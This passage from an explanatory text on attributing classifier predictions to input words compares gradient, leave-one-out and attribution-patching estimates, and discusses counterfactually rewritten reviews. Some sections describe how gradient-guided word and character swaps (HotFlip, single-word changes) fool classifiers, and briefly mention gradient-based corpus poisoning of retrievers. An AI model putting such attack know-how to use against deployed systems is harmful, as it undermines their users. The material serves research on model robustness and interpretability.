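Part of the difference may come from the formula, which divides by the original loss and so inflates the scores of confident models, whose losses are close to zero. In the toy classifier, removing the only word from the text "good" raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.693, for an importance of 4.5. Removing one word from "good, good, good" raises the loss from 0.0025 to 0.0182, for an importance of 6.3. The second removal scores higher even though it lowers the probability of "positive" by less than 0.02, compared with 0.38 for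 the first.

The scores are more useful for finding the causes of errors. An importance of −1 would mean that erasing the word reduced the loss to zero. "Revelatory" came close, at −0.90, in the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Other words with strongly negative scores described the plot, such as "shame" in a positive review, or something that had not happened, such as "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this".

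### How well gradients predict removals

Jain and Wallace computed gradient and leave-one-out scores for networks with attention on twelve tasks, including the Treebank and IMDb. Their gradient score was the absolute value of gradient times embedding. Their leave-one-out score was the size of the change in the output probabilities when they removed the word. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

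Attention weights, their main interest, did not closely match gradient or leave-one-out scores. The average correlation between attention and gradient scores for a bidirectional LSTM was 0.38 to 0.40 on the Treebank, depending on the predicted class, and 0.37 on IMDb. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was 0.33 to 0.34 on the Treebank and 0.30 to 0.31 on IMDb.

Averaged over the tasks, the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores was more than 0.2 higher than that between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than that between attention and gradients. It was therefore roughly 0.5 to 0.6, which means the two measures ranked 75 to 80 per cent of word pairs in the same order.

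*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace's paper, describes the two measures as correlating well. That is fair compared with attention, but the gradient still put a fifth to a quarter of the word pairs in the wrong order. Some of these errors may arise because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients. They also acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, since τ counts a swap between "the" and "of" as heavily as one between "brilliant" and "of". However, both measures are absolute values, so the correlation does not test whether the gradient correctly predicts a rise or fall in probability.

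The agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores probably depends on the network. Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network, which processes each word separately and then takes an average weighted by attention. In this network, attention had a correlation of 0.69 with gradient scores on the Treebank. Its correlation with leave-one-out scores, averaged over the tasks, was about 0.375 higher than in the LSTM. If attention is close to both measures, they are probably also close to each other. This would fit the theory, because the Taylor estimate is more accurate when a network combines words almost linearly.

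### Measurements on language models

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* points out that gradients for language models need considerable extra computation and memory, so they are not a lightweight substitute for removing tokens.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) used token removal to compare gradient methods on six language models and two datasets. Two of the paper's own methods did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. One estimates a token's influence on the whole probability distribution for the next token, and the other estimates its influence on the model's uncertainty. This suggests that the choice of output to differentiate matters for language models too. However, a better ranking of tokens does not mean that the scores predict how much each removal changes the output.

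In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) correlated gradient estimates with the measured effects of removing learned edits to a model's internal states, rather than words. They gave two language models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They then trained a small module to add a vector to the internal state at each token, so that the model's output for one version of the prompt would resemble its output for the other.

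Im and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with 16 steps to estimate how much each added vector contributed. To measure the actual effects, they set one vector at a time to zero and reran the later layers. The median rank correlation between the estimates and the actual effects was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Using only the length of the added vector gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so a good part of the agreement came from longer vectors having larger effects.

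Agreement for words could well be lower. Each correlation covers ten vectors, the five with the largest estimates and five random ones. Including extreme cases tends to raise a correlation. Zero also has a clearer meaning for these edits than for words, because a model without an edit is the ordinary model.

### Subtraction, where the right answer is known

In these comparisons, the gradient score is measured against the actual effect of removing a word. Arras, Osman and colleagues tested both the score and the removal effect against an independent standard. They used the subtraction networks mentioned earlier and 50 others that learned to add. Each input was a sequence of two-entry vectors. Two vectors at random positions held the numbers to add or subtract in their first entry. The other vectors held random numbers in their second entry, which the network had to ignore.

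An ideal attribution for subtraction would correlate 100 per cent with the first number and −100 per cent with the second, and would assign zero to all other positions. The table shows the averages, in per cent, over the 50 networks in each set.

| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of attribution on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, gradient times input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.7 |
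| Addition, occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.8 |
| Subtraction, gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Subtraction, occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |

Occlusion, which here means setting a position's vector to zero, worked almost perfectly for addition. For subtraction, it put 25.4 per cent of the attribution on the two numbers, not far above the roughly 15 per cent they would get if attribution were spread evenly over the 13 or 14 positions.

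Arras, Osman and colleagues think the networks could not handle sequences with only one relevant number. Addition is less vulnerable because a network can add numbers in any order, but to subtract, it must track which number came first. The zero vector was also new to the networks, since every position in training held a nonzero number. That may be why blanking an irrelevant position often changed the output.

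The occlusion scores still correctly record how the output changed on the altered sequences, but they are misleading about how the networks handle ordinary sequences, where the networks subtract almost without error. The task also suits gradient times input, because the correct answer is a linear function of the inputs and the Taylor estimate is exact for linear functions. The experiment shows that removal can be a poor standard, but it gives little reason to expect gradients to do better than removal on film reviews.

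Hase and colleagues describe a similar problem for sentiment. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measures a word's importance by masking it. Every masked input is the same single mask token, which never appeared in the task's training data, so the model's prediction for it depends largely on things like the random seed. If the model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.95 and the mask token 0.5, the word's importance is 0.45. With another seed, the mask token might get 0.9, and the importance of "excellent" would fall to 0.05 even though the model still gives the word 0.95.

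A common form of this objection is that one cannot tell whether the missing word or the unnatural input caused a drop in confidence. Hase and colleagues reject it because, for a given trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the word caused the drop. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but here the score partly reflects chance. They recommend including texts with missing words in the training data so that the model can learn how to treat them.

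### Two words that each suffice

Removal can also fail when the shortened text is natural. Suppose one clearly positive word is enough for a classifier's maximum score, which is the smaller of 1 and S/2, where S is again the sentiment total. The text "good, good" has S = 4 and a score of 1. Removing either word lowers S to 2 but leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives both words zero, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

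The gradient is also zero, because the score is flat at S = 4. The gradient and leave-one-out scores therefore match exactly, as if neither word mattered, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each word 0.5. A high correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores is thus weak evidence that either method has found the words responsible for a prediction.

When words are redundant, the effects of removing each one alone add up to less than the effect of removing them together, whereas for "not good" they added up to more.

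Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found redundancy in word vectors. They trained networks to predict linguistic features of words, such as part of speech, and erased one vector dimension at a time. With GloVe vectors, a widely used set, dimension 31 was the most important for almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 took its place. Accuracy did not drop even when they removed both and retrained. The erasure scores correctly showed that the first networks relied on dimension 31, but a network can do the tasks without it.

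### How a removal changes the other words' scores

An attribution for the original text may not apply after a word is removed. In "the film is not good", the toy classifier gives "good" a gradient-times-embedding score of −2. Removing "not" changes that score to +2. Removing "good" instead changes the score of "not" from −4 to 0, because there is no sentiment left to reverse.

Both scores rise by 4, because both changes come from the same interaction between the two words. The mixed second derivative of the class score is −2, so removing "not", which lowers N by 1, raises the gradient for every sentiment entry by 2. The sentiment entry of "good" is 2, so the product of that entry and its gradient rises by 4.

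Removing a word can change the other words' scores even when its own score is zero. In "not good or bad", the sentiment total is 0, so the class score is 0 with or without "not". But removing "not" changes the score of "good" from −2 to +2 and that of "bad" from +2 to −2. Deleting words in the order of their original scores can therefore give quite different results from recomputing the scores after each deletion.

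Feng and colleagues observed such shifts in a question-answering network. They repeatedly removed the least important word from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The word "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score after the first removal and the lowest after the second. They also attribute these shifts to the output having low first-order but high second-order sensitivity to the removals.

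### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues call this procedure input reduction. It chooses each word to remove by gradient times embedding and stops when any further removal would change the prediction. To find even shorter texts, they also used beam search, trying the removal of each of the five lowest-scoring words and continuing from the most promising results.

Reduction often left one or two words that made no sense on their own, although one might expect the most important words to survive. For example, a network had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

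The table shows the average number of words left after reduction and how accurately crowd workers answered from the original and reduced versions. The tasks are answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), judging how one sentence relates to another (SNLI) and answering questions about an image (VQA). Feng and colleagues shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

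| Task | Words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, "entailment" | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, "neutral" | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, "contradiction" | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The figures for SQuAD are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers, and the average for SNLI covers all three labels. The networks' accuracy was the same on the original and reduced texts, because the procedure keeps the prediction the same. Crowd workers' preferences were split almost evenly between the reduced texts and texts of the same length made by deleting words at random. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classification on IMDb but give no figures.

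They attribute the results partly to overconfidence. Training rewards high confidence in the right label on complete texts, but never trains the network to have low confidence on fragments. The procedure probably contributes too. The word with the lowest score often counts against the predicted label, so removing it should raise the network's confidence. Repeating this step selects for fragments on which the network is confident.

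Input reduction does not show that the attribution was wrong at each step. In one example, a passage names the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. Input reduction removes "Broncos" first. No reader could answer the question without that word, but the network still gives the right answer with high confidence. A low score for "Broncos" is therefore faithful, and Feng and colleagues blame the model, not the method. Leave-one-out would also reveal this fault, but not faults that appear only after several words are removed.

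Feng and colleagues made the fragments more sensible by training the network further to make its predictions on reduced texts as uncertain as possible. The average reduced question on SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on complete questions stayed about the same. The question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". The same training with randomly shortened texts did not help.

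### Confidence and conformity

Wallace and colleagues conclude from such results that a change in confidence is a poor measure of a word's importance. A network can assign very high confidence to a meaningless fragment, so its confidence may stay high after the evidence for the label is gone.

They propose instead to measure how well the training data support a prediction. Their method stores the network's internal representation of every training text at each layer. For a new text, it finds the 75 most similar training texts at each layer. The text's conformity is the share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class, and a word's importance is how much conformity falls when they remove the word. For an LSTM on the Treebank, classifying texts by their neighbours was 86.6 per cent accurate, compared with 86.7 per cent for softmax.

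Conformity gave high scores to fewer words than the two methods based on confidence. In Treebank test sentences, which average about 20 words, gradient times embedding highlighted 5.3 words, leave-one-out with confidence 5.8, and leave-one-out with conformity 3.7. In the 66 positive examples with "terribly", the two confidence methods ranked the word close to 1, where 1 is the most negative word, while conformity gave it an average rank of 7.9.

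The highlighted words match human perception better, which Wallace and colleagues count as an improvement. This makes the scores more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Conformity also describes a different classifier, which labels a text by its neighbours instead of by softmax.

Conformity is also less sensitive to small effects, because it changes only when the mix of labels among the neighbours changes. This filters out some irrelevant words, but it makes redundancy a bigger problem. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a positive review that expresses its opinion in four ways. When one is removed, the other three keep the review close to positive training texts, so no word gets a high score.

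## Replacing one word with another

Replacing a word with another usually produces an ordinary sentence, whereas removing it leaves a gap or puts something artificial in its place. The first-order Taylor expansion can estimate the effect of either change.

Let a be the vector of a word in the text, b the vector of its replacement and g the gradient of the class score with respect to a. The swap changes the vector by b − a, so

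f(with b) − f(with a) ≈ g · (b − a) = g · b − g · a

Removing a word is the case b = 0, which gives −g · a, the negative of the old word's gradient-times-embedding product. The term g · b is the dot product of the same gradient with the embedding of a word that is not in the text.

Estimating the effect of swapping one real word for another needs no baseline, because the estimate uses the difference between their vectors, b − a. Adding the same vector to every word vector changed the toy classifier's removal estimates, but it leaves b − a the same. BERT's position vector also cancels in this difference, as it does with a mask-token baseline.

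The gradient does not depend on the replacement, so one backward pass is enough to rank every vocabulary word at every position. Multiplying the gradients by the embedding matrix gives all the products g · b. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this yields 600,000 estimates. Measuring the effects directly would take about 600,000 runs of the classifier.

### Swaps in the toy classifier

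In "the film is not good", the products are again −2 for "good" and 2 for "bad". Changing "good" to "bad" should therefore raise the score by 2 − (−2) = 4, and it does, from −2 to 2.

| | "the film is not good" | "the film is not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | 2 |
| Gradient for every word | (−1, −4) | (−1, 4) |
| Product for "good" or "bad" | −2 | 2 |
| Product for "not" | −4 | 4 |
| Saliency of every word | 4.12 | 4.12 |

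Both signed products change sign along with the prediction. Saliency stays at 4.12 for all five words, because the swap reverses the sign of one entry of the gradient without changing its size. The two saliency maps are therefore identical, although the label has flipped.

The estimate for replacing "good" with "bad" is exact because only the sentiment total S changes. It can be badly wrong for swaps that change both S and the negation total N.

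| Swap in "the film is not good" | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| "good" to "bad" | 4 | 4 |
| "not" to "bad" | 6 | 2 |
| "not" to "good" | 2 | 6 |
| "good" to "not" | −2 | 2 |

The estimate predicts that replacing "not" with "bad" raises the score more than any other single swap, but replacing "not" with "good" actually raises it most. For replacing "good" with "not", even the sign of the estimate is wrong. Estimates for removing one word were always exact in this classifier, so even here swaps are harder to predict than removals.

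Combining two changes causes the same problem. The estimates for deleting "not" and for changing "good" to "bad" are both +4, which adds up to +8. But each change reverses the sentiment, so together they cancel, and "the film is bad" has the same score as the original, −2. Recomputing the gradient after the first change fixes this. Once "good" has become "bad", the estimate for deleting "not" is −4, and the two estimates correctly add up to 0.

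### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) made early systematic use of the estimate to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model without changing the right answer. It represents a swap as a change to a one-hot vector, with −1 at the old symbol and +1 at the new one, so the estimated effect is the difference between two entries of the one-hot gradient. It differentiates the loss for the true label and searches for the swap that would raise that loss most.

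Their main experiments changed single characters in news articles. To combine several changes, they used beam search, keeping ten altered texts at each step and computing new gradients for each. This fooled a character-based classifier on more than 90 per cent of the articles, even counting only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. A greedy search, which keeps only the best text at each step, did less well.

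Swapping words is more likely to change what a text means, so Ebrahimi and colleagues set strict conditions for swaps when they tested a convolutional network trained on the two-class Stanford Treebank. The two words' vectors had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The words also had to be the same part of speech and could not be two forms of one word. Stop words, such as "the" and "of", could not be replaced. With one or two swaps, they fooled the network on only 41 test sentences, 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly.

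In one of these cases, a negative review calls "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse film, and the swap changes "good" to "terrific". The review is still negative, so the network's new prediction is an error. By contrast, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the true label, so a working classifier should change its prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues exclude such swaps for this reason. Testing whether a classifier's prediction changes when the true label does requires edits meant to change the label, such as human rewrites of whole reviews.

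The similarity threshold is the only one of their conditions that can rule out replacing "good" with "bad", since both words are adjectives and neither is a stop word. The threshold is unreliable for this because word vectors learned from co-occurrence can place opposites close together.

The 2 per cent is also weak evidence of how accurate the estimate is, or of how robust sentiment classifiers are in general. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, replaced one word per sentence and changed a BERT classifier's prediction for 82 per cent of the Treebank sentences it had classified correctly. They required the old and new sentences to have similar vectors, a much looser condition than requiring the old and new words to be similar. This does not guarantee that the original label still applies, but human annotators judged that it did for 93 per cent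 of the altered sentences from another set of film reviews.

### How well the estimate ranks candidate words

A gradient describes how the score changes near the original word's vector, but the vectors of other words are usually far away. If two word vectors have the same length, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length when they are at right angles and twice that length when they point in opposite directions. Replacing a word can therefore be twice as large a step as setting its vector to zero, and the quadratic error grows with the square of the step.

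Saturation makes the gradient estimate even less accurate. In the toy text "good, good, good", replacing one "good" with "bad" lowers the score from 6 to 2 and the probability by 0.117, but the estimated drop from the probability's gradient is only 0.010.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared estimated and true ranks of replacement tokens in retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query by comparing vectors. The token ranked first by the gradient was the best replacement 9 per cent of the time and among the ten best 58 per cent of the time. In a vocabulary of 30,000, a random token would be among the ten best about once in 3,000 tries. The gradient estimate is therefore very useful for narrowing down the candidates but unreliable for choosing one. The figures for a sentiment classifier could be quite different.

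Xu and colleagues provide evidence on sentiment but do not report how closely the estimates matched the true effects. They took BERT classifiers of news topics and film reviews, tried every vocabulary word at every position of each sentence, and recorded which words could flip the prediction. This took 197 GPU hours for the news and 115 for the reviews. On the reviews, 95 per cent of the vocabulary words could each flip the prediction for at least 12.4 per cent of the sentences. Some of these swaps change the meaning or produce nonsense, so not every flip is a classifier error.

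To avoid the exhaustive search, Xu and colleagues estimated the effects of the swaps and tested the most promising ones first. Instead of starting from the original word, they replaced it with BERT's mask token, ran the classifier and computed the gradient there. If m is the mask token's vector and g_m the gradient at that point, the estimate is

f(with b) ≈ f(with m) + g_m · (b − m)

In the toy classifier, with a zero vector as the mask, this corrects all the errors in the table of swaps. Masking "not" gives a score of 2 and a gradient of (1, −4). The estimated score is then 2 + 2 = 4 with "good" and 2 − 2 = 0 with "bad", and both are correct. The original estimate used the gradient to predict the effects of both removing "not" and adding the new word. Here, running the classifier on the masked text measures the effect of removing "not" directly, so the gradient is needed only to predict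 the effect of adding the new word.

The masked version needs one forward and one backward pass for every position, instead of one of each for the whole sentence. Xu and colleagues found the extra computation worthwhile, since for the same computing time the masked version came closer to the exhaustive search than the version that started from the original word. When they needed swaps for a large training set, they used the latter because it was faster.

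### Shortlisting and checking

Because the estimates can be inaccurate, programs usually use them only to make a shortlist. A program ranks all the swaps by their estimates, runs the classifier on the best few dozen or few hundred, and keeps the one with the largest measured effect. To make another change, it computes new gradients and repeats the process. Automatic editors guided by attributions similarly narrow the search by first choosing which words to change.

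Checking the shortlisted swaps removes those that have little effect, but it cannot recover a good swap that the estimate ranked too low to make the shortlist. In the toy example, a shortlist of the two top-ranked swaps would contain "not" to "bad" and one of the swaps with an estimate of 4. It would leave out "not" to "good", which has the largest actual effect but an estimate of only 2.

Xu and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how many effective swaps such a procedure misses. In the exhaustive search, 9.1 per cent of the sentence-word pairs for the news classifier and 16.2 per cent for the review classifier could flip the prediction. Their main results, which appear to come from the shortlist, imply 8.5 and 13.6 per cent. If both sets of figures cover the same sentences, the shortlist found about 93 per cent of the effective pairs for news and 84 per cent for reviews. The gradient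 is only partly responsible for this, because the procedure also tried words that had already flipped many other sentences. A pair also counts as found if the word flips the prediction at any position in the sentence.

### The same formula inside the network

The vectors a and b can also be activations, the numbers that a component inside the network outputs for a given text. Researchers who study how language models work use the formula this way. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses two prompts that differ in one name. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary", and if Mary gives the bag instead, it should continue with "John".

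Activation patching finds which components carry this information by running the second prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the first, then measuring exactly how much the score of "Mary" rises relative to that of "John". This takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates the effect as g · (b − a), where a and b are the component's activations on the two prompts. It covers all the components with two forward passes and one backward pass. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, the small parallel units within its attention layers, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times on a 100-token prompt.

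Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. He recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking them with exact measurements.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, plotted estimates against measured effects in a small model that completes the documentation of computer code. A straight line accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, from which they concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. But noise alone could explain this slope, because the best-fit line between two quantities with the same spread has a slope equal to their correlation, which here is √0.27, or 0.52. Several outliers that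 they examined more closely are better evidence of overestimation, since the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value. Despite these errors, the estimates recovered the groups of components identified in earlier studies better overall than a slower method based on exact patching.

Underestimates matter more than overestimates for a shortlist, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two common causes. In the first, an attention weight is saturated, so its gradient is close to zero even though the new activation would change the weight a lot. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the second, a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small error in either effect can then make the estimated total far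 too small. To address this, they repeated the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averaged the absolute values.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Among other changes, this treats the standard deviations in normalisation layers as constants, as Ali and colleagues had proposed for word attributions. The table shows correlations with exact patching for four of the eight models tested, on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP. The MLP layers process each token's vector separately.

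| Activations patched | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.23, 0.55 |
| Attention outputs | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| MLP outputs | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The plain estimate's accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to useless, even across layers of the same model. RelP is better almost everywhere, but its correlations are lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models.

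Another approach is to calculate the missing quadratic term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of effects. Without this term, the error ranged from 7.4 to 68.7 per cent across 14 combinations of model and task. In the best case, adding the term reduced the error from 7.4 to 0.6 per cent. It helped much less on factual recall tasks, and in one case the correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting that change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18 per cent.

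The correction also seems worse than exact patching for a single component. It needs at least one extra backward pass per component, and Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Exact patching needs only one forward pass and has no approximation error.

The same objection applies to computing the gradient halfway between the old and new activations. The midpoint depends on the replacement, so one backward pass can no longer rank a whole vocabulary. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the measured effects. In the toy classifier, the midpoint estimate is exact even for the pair of changes with the earlier estimate of +8. Halfway, S is 0 and N is 0.5, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the estimate is 0.

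The reliability of the plain estimate still depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing the direction words in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the exact effect was negative.

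Some exact measurements are therefore necessary, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses them to correct the other estimates too. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. The method measures a small representative sample exactly and adds the sample's median error to every estimate it has not checked. It uses the remaining computing time to check the components with the largest estimates. Compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18 per cent on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

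The sample of components has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error for Gemma-2-9B nearly doubled on two of three tasks. Corrections learned on some prompts do not always work on others. They reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent when models recalled facts, but raised it by 52 per cent for one model on the task with two names.

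## Rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment

A review usually expresses its opinion in several places, and a rewrite has to change enough of them for the opposite label to apply. In a short sentence, replacing "good" with "bad" can be enough. Researchers collect rewritten reviews mainly to train better classifiers, but they also seem to offer a standard for judging attributions, because a person has marked the words that separate a positive review from a negative one.

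### How people rewrote the reviews

Counterfactually augmented data combines original texts with rewrites that have a different label. To collect it for sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and randomly sampled 2,500 training reviews, half of them positive. They paid two crowd workers to rewrite each review, at $0.65 per rewrite. A rewrite took about five minutes in pilot studies. The researchers rejected about 2 per cent of the rewrites and randomly chose one of the rest for each review. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

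Many edits do more than replace an adjective. One worker changed the description of a world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. A third kept the statement that an ending is shocking, but added in brackets that there is hardly any "reason to continue watching past 10 minutes". Some workers also changed the star rating a reviewer had included in the text.

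### Training on one version and testing on the other

The table shows the percentage accuracy of three classifiers on the original test reviews and on their rewrites. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier based on how often each word occurs.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, rewritten | LSTM, original | LSTM, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
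| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 rewrites | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both, about 3,400 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the rewrites, and training it on 19,000 originals raised its accuracy only to 60.9 per cent. BERT lost much less accuracy, which Kaushik and colleagues think may be because it was pretrained on a larger body of text.

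The rewrites also seem easier to classify. An SVM trained and tested on rewrites reached 91.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.0 per cent for one trained and tested on originals. Workers reversing a review probably choose unambiguous words, and "great", "best" and "amazing" are among the words they inserted most often to make a review positive.

The linear models trained on the original reviews gave "horror" a strongly negative weight and "romantic" one of the most positive weights. Neither word expresses an opinion, so the workers left both unchanged. If 70 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative, then 70 of the 100 rewrites are positive, and the two sets together contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word. A model trained on both sets can no longer use the word to predict the label, and Kaushik and colleagues found that such genre words stopped being strong predictors.

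The same mechanism can make a classifier ignore useful words. In the review with the shocking ending, "shocking" appears in both versions, so a classifier trained on this pair learns that the word does not matter. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) prove for a simple linear model that training on such pairs can be worse than training on the originals alone if the edits cover too few of the features that reliably indicate the label.

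They also found the effect in practice when they trained RoBERTa on a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another. Trained on 1,400 examples from pairs in which workers had only inserted words, the model scored 79.3 per cent on new pairs of this kind, compared with 74.9 per cent for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. On pairs in which workers had replaced words, it scored only 67.8 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for the model trained on ordinary examples.

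Evidence on whether training on rewrites helps models handle new kinds of text differs by task. For natural language inference, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. For sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Models trained on pairs of original and rewritten reviews outperformed those trained on an equal number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Yelp, for instance, rose from 85.3 to 89.4 per cent.

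Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to rewrite reviews more loosely than small edits allow. In some settings, training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than training on human edits did. But a looser rewrite also changes words for reasons unrelated to sentiment, which makes it a less useful guide to which words matter.

### Should attributions fall on the edited words?

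The case for using rewrites to judge attributions is that the edits mark the words that determine a review's label. A good classifier uses those same words, so an attribution that reflects the classifier should give them the highest scores.

The edits are only a rough guide to what determines the label, because there are many ways to reverse a review. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap between two workers' edits to the same review as the number of positions both changed, divided by the number at least one changed. The overlap was 25.5 per cent on average, so if each worker changed ten positions, about four would be the same. It was 41.6 per cent for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2 per cent for the longest ones. An attribution that matched one worker's edits perfectly would therefore match another's rather badly.

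Inserted words cause a further problem because they have no counterpart in the original review. When a worker changes "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", both original words remain, but "is" no longer comes right before "fantastic". Some edited words also have little to do with sentiment. When workers made positive reviews negative, "movie" and "film" were the two words they removed most often and also the two they inserted most often.

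The assumption that the classifier uses the edited words can be wrong. In the earlier example, "a horror film with a tedious plot", a worker reverses the review by changing "tedious" to "gripping". But a linear classifier might give "horror" −3, "tedious" −0.2, "gripping" 0.2 and every other word 0.

| Text | Score | "horror" | "tedious" or "gripping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a horror film with a tedious plot | −3.2 | −3 | −0.2 |
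| a horror film with a gripping plot | −2.8 | −3 | 0.2 |

Gradient times embedding, which is exact for such a classifier, attributes nearly all of the negative label to "horror", which the worker did not edit. It also correctly predicts that the edit raises the score by only 0.4, too little to change the label. Scoring attributions by overlap with the edits would therefore favor an unfaithful attribution that highlighted "tedious".

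The accuracies above set bounds on how often classifiers respond correctly to the edits. If a classifier labels both versions of a review correctly, the edits must have changed its prediction, because the rest of the text is the same. The SVM trained on 1,707 originals correctly labelled 80.0 per cent of the original test reviews and 51.0 per cent of the rewrites, so it labelled both versions correctly for between 31 and 51 per cent of the pairs. For BERT, the share was between 69.6 and 82.2 per cent. The assumption is much safer for BERT than for the SVM, but it still fails for many reviews.

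Even if the comparison includes only pairs that the classifier gets right, a faithful attribution may give its highest score to an unedited word. For example, the toy classifier correctly labels both "the film is not good" and its edited version, "the film is not bad". But in the original, "not" has a larger effect than "good", so a faithful attribution ranks "not" first.

Agreement with human edits therefore measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Low agreement may mean that the attribution is wrong, that the classifier uses other words, or that another worker would have changed other words. The rewrite is more useful for testing the attribution's predictions. One can add up the estimated effects of the edits, run the classifier on the rewrite, and compare the estimated change in score with the actual change. This test requires no assumption about which words the classifier should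 use.

### Attributions on both versions

Computing attributions on both versions of a review also shows whether the scores of the unedited words change. They stay the same in a linear classifier, as the −3 for "horror" does, but change in the toy classifier. The next table gives attributions for the positive class.

| | "the film is not good" | "the film is not bad" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | −2 | 2 | 4 |
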